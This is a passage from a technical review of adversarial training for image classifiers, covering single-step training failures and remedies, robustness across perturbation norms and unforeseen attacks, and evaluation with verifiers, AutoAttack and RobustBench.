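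Teymourian and colleagues' measurements on a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 8/255 fit this view. Under FGSM, the network's accuracy was 38.17% at an epsilon of 3/255 but 91.33% at 5/255, even though the second perturbation was larger. Under PGD, accuracy was below 0.2% at both, so the network had almost no robustness even to perturbations less than half the size of those used in training. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network does well only at certain perturbation sizes.

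They also propose a drop in the cosine similarity between two gradients as a warning sign. Each training step already computes the first gradient to build the attack, and the second, taken at the attacked image, requires little extra work. The two point in similar directions when the loss is nearly linear. In one run, their cosine similarity began to fall at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

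### Remedies for single-step training

Single-step training takes little compute, so researchers have tried to prevent the collapse without adding many attack steps. The method in *Fast is better than free* starts the attack from random noise within the allowed region, takes one step slightly longer than epsilon, and clips the result back to the region. In CIFAR-10 tests by Teymourian and colleagues, this method had 41.89% accuracy under PGD at 9/255, compared with 0.04% for plain FGSM training and 45.94% for training with ten-step PGD.

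But random starts are not reliable. Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on their own attack with a random first step. It reached more than 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Teymourian and colleagues found that the newer version also collapsed in most of the dataset and network combinations they tested.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead penalised the curvature that makes a single step misleading. For random noise $\eta$ within epsilon, they added a multiple of the following term to the training loss:

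$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the gradients at the original and noisy images point the same way. It works on CIFAR-10 but requires an extra gradient computation. On PathMNIST, a set of small colorectal tissue images, Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, and none gave more than 8.65% accuracy under PGD.

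N-FGSM adds noise of up to twice epsilon and does not clip the result, so its training perturbations can be larger than epsilon. Its success is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation that random starts help because clipping makes the perturbations smaller on average. Teymourian and colleagues suggest that variety in the perturbations matters more, because the network then can't lower its training loss by adjusting its outputs at only a few points around each image.

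Their own method, SORA, also varies the step but bases its maximum length on an estimate of the curvature. Let $g$ be the gradient at the starting point and $p$ its sign. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the loss after a step of length $\alpha$ is approximately

$$L(x + \alpha p) \;\approx\; L(x) + \alpha \lVert g \rVert_1 + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\, p^\top H p.$$

If the loss curves downward along $p$, this expression has a maximum at some step length $\alpha^*$. Computing $H$ would be too expensive, but the gradient $g'$ after a step of length $\alpha$ contains the information needed:

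$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p^\top g' / \lVert g \rVert_1}$$

If the gradient has hardly changed, the denominator is close to zero and the method uses its maximum step, twice epsilon. It uses a shorter step when the gradient has changed a lot. In practice, SORA replaces the $\alpha$ in the numerator with a small constant, uses each batch's estimate for the next batch, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and $\alpha^*$.

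Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with N-FGSM and two other single-step methods, ATAS and MultiGrad, on CIFAR-10. ATAS takes shorter steps on images with larger gradients. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starts and changes only the pixels on which all three agree. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
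|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6% / 61.5% | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |
| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 43.3% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |

All four methods work at 4/255. Mądry and colleagues had explained this by noting that the loss is often close enough to linear over a small region for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations. At larger epsilons the methods' results diverge. MultiGrad's robust accuracy nearly matches the best at 12/255 but falls to zero at 16/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images is slightly higher at 16/255 than at 12/255, so measuring only ordinary accuracy would not reveal the collapse. At 16/255, N-FGSM is about two points more robust than SORA but more than six points less accurate on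 unaltered images.

Ten-step PGD can also miss a failure. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM with its default settings had 18.84% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 1.90% under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, compared with 35.54% for SORA. A remedy that works on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 may therefore fail on other images or at a larger epsilon.

### Whether multi-step attacks escape the problem

PGD also only approximates the inner maximum, so in principle a network can have a degenerate minimum for PGD too. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found evidence of one on MNIST when they trained a network to resist three kinds of perturbation at once.

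They began with a network trained only on L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Like the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, it had learned filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold, here about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0, so an L-infinity attack within 0.3 can't push them past the threshold. An attack limited in L1 or L2 norm can, because it may change a few pixels by a large amount. However, it can't use the gradient to find which pixels to change.

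With L2 perturbations limited to 2, this network's accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that PGD overstates the L2 robustness of their MNIST network, probably for the same reason. Neither network had trained on L2 perturbations, so this does not show that PGD training failed.

Tramèr and Boneh then trained two networks on perturbations in all three norms, with limits of 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. For each image, one network trained on whichever of the three perturbations had the highest loss, and the other trained on all three. Their accuracy was 52.4% and 49.9%, respectively, when the attacker could use the most effective attack from any of the norms on each image. Separate networks, each trained and tested on a single norm, reached 91.1% for L-infinity, 78.5% for L1 and 71.8% for L2.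 A single network could have reached up to 71.8% against all three if resisting perturbations in one norm did not make it harder to resist those in another.

Gradient masking accounts for part of the shortfall. Both networks had learned the threshold filters, which protect against L-infinity attacks but also stop gradient attacks in the other norms from working properly. For the network trained on the worst perturbation, L2 accuracy was 75.7% under PGD, 59.7% under the Boundary Attack and 56.0% under all L2 attacks combined. The rest of the shortfall may come from a trade-off between norms.

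The single-norm networks show that training does not always end in a degenerate minimum when one exists. Under L2 PGD, the network with threshold filters had 78.1% accuracy and the network trained on L2 PGD had 74.7%, so the threshold filters were the better solution by the measure used in L2 training. Under all the L2 attacks together, however, the threshold network had only 11.3% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for the L2-trained network. Training on L2 alone had found a far more robust solution, despite its higher training loss. In the three-norm networks, by contrast, the L-infinity examples pushed training toward the filters.

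A multi-step attack can also be too predictable. Tramèr and Boneh used an L1 attack that changes only the pixels with the largest gradients at each step. When they kept the share of pixels fixed, the network overfitted and did not become generally robust. Choosing the share at random for each attack prevented this, much as varied steps help single-step training.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained on L-infinity and L1 perturbations together showed little sign of masking. The network trained on the worse of the two kept about 63% accuracy under gradient-based L1 attacks and 83.4% under the gradient-free attack. The MNIST result may therefore depend on that dataset's nearly black-and-white images, where thresholding works unusually well.

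### Stronger attacks and borrowed attacks

Mądry and colleagues reply that networks should be trained on the strongest attack available. To reach a degenerate minimum against PGD, a network would have to make the attack fail even though it recomputes the gradient at every step and starts from a new random point each time. Results on their released CIFAR-10 network support this view, since later attacks lowered its accuracy only about three points below the result of a single PGD run. The network trained on FGSM lost all its robust accuracy when the attack changed. PGD training in a single norm has therefore produced robustness that extends well beyond the training attack, although nobody has proved that it always will.

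Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a way to remove the incentive for masking with less computation. It uses attacks on the current network as well as perturbations built on other networks whose parameters are fixed. Changing the current network's parameters cannot weaken the perturbations built on the other networks, so the only way to lower the loss on them is to classify them correctly.

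Ensemble training reduced masking in Inception ResNet v2, another large ImageNet network. The single-step attack produced 17% as much loss as the multi-step attack after ordinary training, 8% after single-step adversarial training and 14% after ensemble training. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the network with perturbations built on networks not used in its training. The most harmful of these caused an error rate of 34.5% after single-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training, compared with 20.2% on unaltered images. The ensemble-trained network placed first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defenders' parameters.

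But ensemble training did not make the networks robust to attackers who could see their parameters. Error rates under multi-step attacks and the attack with a random first step were similar to those after single-step training. Training can't weaken perturbations borrowed from other networks, but these perturbations aren't designed for the network being trained, so they may be far from its worst case. The theoretical guarantee for ensemble training also covers new attacks only if they are not much stronger than those used in training.

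For the three-norm problem on MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, which would take a lot of computation, or extending certified defences to several norms. Training for a certificate can avoid the degenerate minimum because it lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound. If the upper bound is low, no harmful perturbation exists, regardless of the gradients. But certified defences prove much less robustness than adversarial training achieves in tests, and Tramèr and Boneh expect the gap to grow when a certificate must cover several norms.

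## The view that it secures only the kind of perturbation it trains on

The attacks on the released networks of Mądry and colleagues differed in design, but all had to stay within the L-infinity limit used in training. On a third view, the robustness they measured is real but covers only perturbations within that limit. A slightly larger change, or a small change of another kind, may still fool the network.

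Robustness sometimes extends beyond the perturbations used in training. In the worked example, a classifier trained against shifts of 0.06 withstood every L-infinity shift below 1 because the strong feature it relied on happened to be that hard to change. The training objective did not require this, and a network that relies on other features may lack this extra robustness.

### Beyond the training epsilon

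Mądry and colleagues tested their two networks at values of epsilon other than the one used in training. At smaller values, both were at least as accurate as at the training value. At larger values, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined smoothly, but the MNIST network's dropped sharply just past 0.3, its training epsilon.

Their tentative explanation lies in the threshold filters that the MNIST network learned in its first layer. The trained network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. For one of the released networks, Tramèr and Boneh give approximate formulas for what the three filters return at a pixel value $x$:

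$$\max(0,\,0.6(x-0.3)),\qquad \max(0,\,1.34(x-0.3)),\qquad \max(0,\,0.86(x-0.7))$$

With an epsilon of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only from 0 to 0.3, where all three filters still return zero. The attacker can lower a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, but the middle filter then returns 0.54, so white remains easy to tell from black. With an epsilon of 0.35, a black pixel can reach 0.35, where the middle filter returns only about 0.07, but the attacker can produce this signal at hundreds of background pixels at once.

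Accuracy had to fall at some perturbation size, since an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. The thresholds would explain why it fell so soon after 0.3, but they are not enough to make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built the thresholds and other traits of the trained network into new networks by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image.

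### Apparent robustness in other norms

The same thresholds probably mask the gradient, which made the MNIST network look robust in L2 until Mądry and colleagues tried a gradient-free attack. PGD had found no L2 adversarial examples even at an epsilon of 4.5, although changes of that size can turn one digit into another.

Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained MNIST network gained almost no robustness outside its training norm. Its accuracy was 11.3% under all their L2 attacks together, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network, and 12.1% under L1 attacks with a limit of 10, compared with 12.4% for the ordinary network. Some researchers had called this overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh think that is somewhat unfair, because the network did learn to resist L-infinity attacks, as it was trained to.

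More robustness carries over between norms on CIFAR-10. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained one network on L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.03 and another on L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. The L-infinity network kept 57.3% accuracy under L2 attacks, about four points less than the L2 network, but 16.0% under L1 attacks of up to 12.

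The overlap between the perturbation sets probably explains much of this difference. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image moves each of them by about 0.009, well within the L-infinity limit of 0.03. An L1 attacker with a budget of 12 can change a dozen numbers from 0 to 1, and L-infinity training never includes changes that large. So "the kind of perturbation it trains on" should not be read as the name of a norm, because training in one norm helps against another when the two allow many of the same harmful changes.

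### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh prove that when a network fails in a second norm, training it in that norm too cannot always fix the problem. They use the artificial problem from the worked example, which has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, and let the attacker make either L-infinity changes of up to 0.06 or L1 changes of up to 2.

An L1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$. The same change applied to the weak features moves their sum by at most 2, which is negligible next to the sum's mean of 300 and standard deviation of 100. The L-infinity attacker can move the sum by 600 but cannot change the sign of the strong feature. The table shows the accuracy of the two simple classifiers under one fixed perturbation of each kind.

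| Classifier | Every weak feature shifted by 0.06 against the label | Strong feature flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 5% |

Each row adds up to 100%, and Tramèr and Boneh show that this holds for every possible classifier. If an input has label $+1$, shifting its weak features by 0.06 against the label makes them look exactly as they would under $-1$, while the strong feature still points to $+1$. Flipping the strong feature of an input with label $-1$ also produces a strong feature that points to $+1$ and weak features that point to $-1$. The two perturbed inputs come from the same distribution but have opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

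The average accuracy against the two perturbations is therefore 50%, no better than always answering $+1$. A real attacker can only lower this accuracy, for example by leaving the strong feature alone where it is already wrong, which reduces the 5% in the table to zero. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

The conflict depends on the limits as well as the norms. If the L1 limit is below 1, no allowed change flips the sign of the strong feature, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps 95% accuracy against both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh also note that their distribution is much simpler than real data. The theorem shows that it can be impossible for one classifier to be robust to two kinds of small change, but experiments are needed to tell whether this is true for images.

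They prove a similar result for rotations and translations. The features now form a grid, like pixels, and the strong feature varies slightly around the label instead of always being $+1$ or $-1$. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them makes no difference, and a small rotation or translation has no effect except to move the strong feature to one of $N$ positions. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. A classifier can resist this movement by ignoring all $N$ positions and using the remaining weak features, but an L-infinity attacker can then override them. If the classifier relies on the strong feature instead, the spatial attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. The average accuracy against the two attackers is at most $1/2 + O(1/\sqrt{N})$, which approaches $1/2$ as $N$ grows.

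### The cost on real images

The conflict was much milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on two kinds of perturbation, using whichever kind produced the higher loss on each image. If the attacker can choose the kind for each image, such a network can at best match the weaker of two networks that are each trained and tested on only one kind.

The last column of the table gives accuracy under an attack that mixes the two kinds. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the attacker could rotate an image by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and add L-infinity noise of up to 2/255, each half of the usual limit.

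| Images and perturbations | Weaker specialist | Trained on both, attacker chooses one | Trained on both, attacker mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation-translation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation-translation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Robustness to both kinds of perturbation lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points here, and Tramèr and Boneh put the usual loss at 5 to 10. That loss is well worth accepting if both attacks are possible. On CIFAR-10, the network trained only on L-infinity noise kept 8.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose between noise and rotation, and the network trained only on rotations and translations had 0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks.

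The CIFAR-10 networks trained on two kinds of perturbation reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so any conflict between the two kinds did not stop the networks from fitting both on images they had seen. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these networks memorize more because they fail to learn features that resist both attacks.

A network trained on two kinds of attack can still be vulnerable to mixtures of them. For a linear classifier, an attacker gains nothing by combining two norms. If the worst L-infinity perturbation lowers the margin by $a$ and the worst L1 perturbation lowers it by $b$, then a mixture with shares $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ lowers it by at most $\beta a + (1-\beta) b$, which never exceeds the larger of $a$ and $b$. The CIFAR-10 network lost only about three points to such mixtures, as one would expect if it is close to linear around each image. Mixtures of noise and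 rotation have no such bound, and the MNIST network, though trained on both attacks, lost 21 points when digits were slightly rotated and slightly noisy.

### Perturbations absent from training

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, describe the general problem as training on one perturbation set while the attacker uses a strictly larger one. A low worst-case loss on the smaller set does not bound the loss outside it. Researchers have to measure a network's robustness there, and the result depends on which perturbations they try.

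In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They tested the networks with six attacks other than L-infinity and L2: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to an image's JPEG-compressed form, and simulated fog, snow and textured noise. Their score compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack, so 100 means the two are equal. Averaged over the six attacks, ordinary training scored 14.0, the best network trained on L-infinity attacks scored 42.3, and the best trained on L2 attacks scored 50.7.

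Adversarial training therefore gives some robustness outside the training norm, but much less than training on those other attacks directly. The L2 network improved even against warping and snow, which have little in common with L2 noise, but not against fog. Raising the training epsilon did not close the gap. When Kang and colleagues raised it from 4/255 to 32/255, the L-infinity score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the score on the six attacks not used in training fell from 42.3 to 31.8, a decline that an evaluation using only L-infinity attacks would have missed.

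The result also depends on the size of the test perturbations. One of their L2-trained networks appeared to resist warping when the warps were small, but larger warps showed that it did not. Testing at a single small size could have wrongly suggested that its robustness transferred.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) expanded the paper under the same title, using 19 attacks outside the usual norms. Each attack alters the image through adjustable quantities, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and PGD searches for settings that make the network fail. The new score is plain accuracy averaged over eight of the attacks, at strengths chosen so that people can still recognize the image. The table gives the accuracy of three versions of ResNet-50 on full ImageNet.

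| Attack | Ordinary training | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood-grain pattern | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bands) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixelation | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor (textured noise) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
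| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because of its higher average, but that advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, both adversarially trained networks average about 10%. Both improved substantially against wood grain, glitches and snow, but barely against polygons and textured noise. Under an L-infinity attack at 4/255, which adds small pixel noise, their accuracy was 38.9% and 34.1%, well above their accuracy against any of those seven attacks.

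Adversarial training is also not the only source of this wider robustness. DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels or attacks, averaged 27.7% on the eight attacks. A large ConvNeXt averaged 19.2%, although L-infinity attacks at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. Both networks are much bigger and more modern than ResNet-50, so the comparison does not show that adversarial training is useless. A ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters averaged 9.7% after ordinary training, while an L-infinity-trained ConvNeXt of about the same size averaged 22.3%. Resistance to pixel noise and resistance to these other changes are correlated, but a network can have a fair amount of one and none of the other.

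### Training on several norms at once

If robustness belongs to the perturbation set used in training, the obvious remedy is a larger set. Maini and colleagues trained on the union of three, so that an attacker could choose L-infinity, L2 or L1 perturbations, each with its own limit. Tramèr and Boneh had run a separate attack for each norm and trained on the worst result or on all of them. Maini and colleagues combined the norms inside a single attack, which they call multi steepest descent. At every step it computes one candidate for each norm $p$ and keeps the candidate with the highest loss:

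$$\delta_p^{t+1} = \Pi_{p}\big(\delta^{t} + v_p(\delta^{t})\big), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}} L(\theta, x + \delta_p^{t+1}, y)$$

Here $v_p$ is the step that raises the loss fastest for its size in norm $p$, and $\Pi_p$ returns the perturbation to the region that norm $p$ allows. The attack can thus follow an L2 step with an L1 step, which three separate attacks can't do. The table gives the results on MNIST, with limits of 0.3, 2 and 10.

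| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| All three separate attacks | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

Training on the combined attack gave 58.4% accuracy against all three norms, compared with 3.7% for L-infinity training. Part of its lead over training on the separate attacks may be due to tuning, since Tramèr and Boneh had reached 52.4% with the worst-of-three method, under their own set of attacks. The combined attack is easier to tune, however. About 40% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for it gave more than 50% accuracy, whereas only 10% of the worst-of-three settings gave more than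 40%.

The threshold filters reappeared in the networks trained on separate attacks, as did the weakness to gradient-free attacks. The network trained by multi steepest descent had fewer of these filters, but it was almost 28 points less accurate against L-infinity attacks than the network trained on L-infinity alone. The tradeoff was much better on CIFAR-10. With limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, the method kept 47.0% accuracy against all three norms, compared with 15.6% for L-infinity training alone, and lost less than three points against L-infinity attacks.

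Training on a second norm doesn't always help, however. Kang and colleagues found that joint L-infinity and L2 training took about twice the computation of L2 training and raised the score on attacks absent from training only from 50.7 to 50.9. Joint L-infinity and L1 training did worse than L1 training alone, even against L-infinity attacks, where joint training scored 44 and L1 training scored 59 at the largest limits they compared.

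Kaufmann and colleagues tested a different multi-norm method, which trains a second network to generate the perturbations. The method averaged 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. They call this a large gain over single-norm training, but its size is unclear because they give that baseline as 21.4% in one place and as high as 45.8% in another. Single-norm training with a thousand times as many images, most of them synthetic, reached about the same level.

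Training on a union thus uses three norms, each with its own epsilon, instead of one. This secures a much larger set of perturbations, and on CIFAR-10 it does so with little downside. But someone still has to specify the set in advance, and it leaves out rotations, mixtures that include rotations, and snow.

### Training on a perceptual distance

Another approach replaces the norm with a measure of how different two images look. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to train on every change too small for people to notice. Nobody can compute human perception directly, so they used LPIPS, a distance based on the internal activations of an image network. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of these activations for image $x$, rescaled so that large layers do not dominate, the distance is

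$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2.$$

Two images are close in this distance if the network processes them similarly, even when many of their pixels differ. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the distance with people's judgements of seven kinds of perturbation and found that the two agreed well.

The training attack looks for an image $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier mislabels while $d(x, \tilde{x})$ stays within a limit $\epsilon$. Returning an image to this region is hard, because a neural network defines its boundary. The attack therefore subtracts a penalty from its objective when the distance exceeds the limit:

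$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, d(x, \tilde{x}) - \epsilon\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the highest score of any wrong label minus the correct label's score, and the attack adjusts $\lambda$ until the image it finds is close enough to the original. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack in place of PGD.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting network on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks it had not trained on: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. When the attacker could choose any of the five for each image, the network was 32.5% accurate. A network trained on L2 perturbations was 12.3% accurate, and one trained on L-infinity perturbations was 0.5% accurate.

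This is the best evidence against the view that a network can resist only the attacks its designers thought of, since nobody had to list the five attacks. It is weaker evidence that robustness spreads beyond the perturbation set. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual norm-limited and spatial attacks lie almost entirely within the perceptual set, so most of the test perturbations were similar to those the network had trained on. The perceptual set was a better one to train on, and the network became robust to much of it.

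Such a large set is also hard to secure. On the same 100 classes, their own attack reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy with changes that people could not perceive. Some attacks also fall outside the set by design. A conspicuous sticker can fool a classifier without changing what the image shows, but the perceptual limit may exclude it because people can see it.

Perceptual training gained less on attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues had not chosen. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, also on 100 classes, it averaged 26.2% over the eight attacks, compared with 22.6% for the best training in a single norm. Adding Dai and colleagues' penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised the average to 29.5%.

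## How robustness up to epsilon is measured

Suppose three networks each keep 50% accuracy under ten-step PGD at an epsilon of 8/255. The first would keep most of that accuracy well beyond 8/255. The second withstands every perturbation within 8/255 on half the images but fails at 10/255. In the third, nearly every image has a perturbation within 8/255 that causes a misclassification, but ten-step PGD fails to find it on about half of them. Because all three get the same score, a weak test can't distinguish between the three views of adversarial training.

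A weak test overstates robustness more for some networks than for others. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks of standard types within an L2 limit of 0.25. Of the images that ViT-B/16 labelled correctly, 60.1% were still labelled correctly after ten-step PGD, but only 8.4% were after 200 steps. For DINO ViT-S/16, the same change lowered the share by only two points. Across all 42 networks, the share after ten steps had almost no rank correlation with the later drop (-0.006). The longer test took 41 GPU-hours and the shorter one took two, which is a strong incentive to stop early.

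### Limits from attacks and limits from proofs

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because they may miss harmful perturbations. The share of images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate is a lower limit, because the proof method may be too crude to certify every image on which the model is robust.

Exact verification can determine whether an image has a harmful perturbation within epsilon. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) calls a verifier complete if, given enough time, it finds either such a perturbation or a proof that none exists. An incomplete verifier is usually faster but leaves some images undecided however long it runs.

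In an imaginary example of how the limits might narrow toward the true value, a network mislabels 100 of 1,000 test images before any attack.

| Test added | Images wrong or shown vulnerable | Images proved robust | Robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 0 | 0% and 90% |
| PGD | 450 | 0 | 0% and 55% |
| Several stronger attacks | 490 | 0 | 0% and 51% |
| Incomplete verifier | 490 | 280 | 28% and 51% |
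| Complete verifier with a time limit | 540 | 430 | 43% and 46% |
| Complete verifier without a time limit | 552 | 448 | 44.8% exactly |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was about ten points too high, and the incomplete verifier's was about 17 points too low. Attacks set the upper limit on robust accuracy and proofs set the lower one, so new results can only narrow the range. For most large networks, the process stops at the third row because no verifier can handle them.

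Even the exact figure applies only to these 1,000 images. If they are a random sample, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the robust accuracy on all such images could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 48%.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the tester has no step size, loss or number of restarts to choose.

Its first attack is APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size and runs for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss. The first step has length $2\epsilon$, long enough to cross the whole allowed region. At fixed checkpoints, starting at step 22, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found so far, so the search gradually becomes more local.

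The second attack uses APGD with a different loss, because cross-entropy can fail for a trivial reason. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 2, 1 and 0. The correct label, with score 2, gets a probability of about 0.67, and the gradient of the loss is a usable size. Multiplying every score by 200 changes no prediction, but the wrong labels now have probabilities of about $10^{-87}$ or less, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's loss divides by a difference between scores, so the multiplication cancels out:

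$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, $z_t$ is the score of the wrong label that the attack aims for, and $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The attack tries the nine most likely wrong labels in turn. A CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues had this problem of scale. Its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% under APGD with the new loss.

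FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than the one that most increases the loss within epsilon. At each step, it approximates the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat and moves towards it. It succeeds if the final perturbation is no larger than epsilon. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

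AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Two attacks that each reduce accuracy to 50% can together reduce it much further if they succeed on different images. The table gives results for four CIFAR-10 networks at an epsilon of about 8/255. One is from Mądry et al., and the other three are defences published in 2020 by Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al.

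| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the Mądry network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, as one would expect if none of them is failing. On the others, at least one attack fails badly while another works. APGD with the new loss was the most dependable. Across all the networks without random components, it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

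Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### The RobustBench protocol

The public ranking RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every submitted network, independently of the people who trained it. Croce and colleagues fixed epsilon in advance at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet. The attacker knows everything about the network. If anyone finds an attack that does better than AutoAttack, the ranking also reports the lower accuracy.

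RobustBench excludes three types of model, because each can make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust:

- models whose gradient with respect to the input is zero, for instance because they round pixel values to a few levels;
- models with random components, which may label the same image differently on each run;
- models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image, which makes the gradient very expensive or difficult to compute.

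Croce and colleagues accept that these exclusions may bias the ranking, and say they will lift the exclusions if someone finds a reliable standard test for such models. A network missing from the ranking therefore differs from a low-ranked one, because nobody has used this protocol to show that the missing network is weak.

AutoAttack can also overstate the robustness of models that meet the rules, and it raises a warning when its result looks unreliable. For the network from Xiao and colleagues in the table above, one reason for concern is that Square Attack did much better than any attack that used gradients. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

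### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. If a defence rounds its inputs, the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and keep it when checking the prediction. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step in their tests of randomized defences. One of these defences, from Grathwohl and colleagues, had a reported accuracy of 47.6% at an epsilon of 8/255, but its accuracy in these tests was about 10%.

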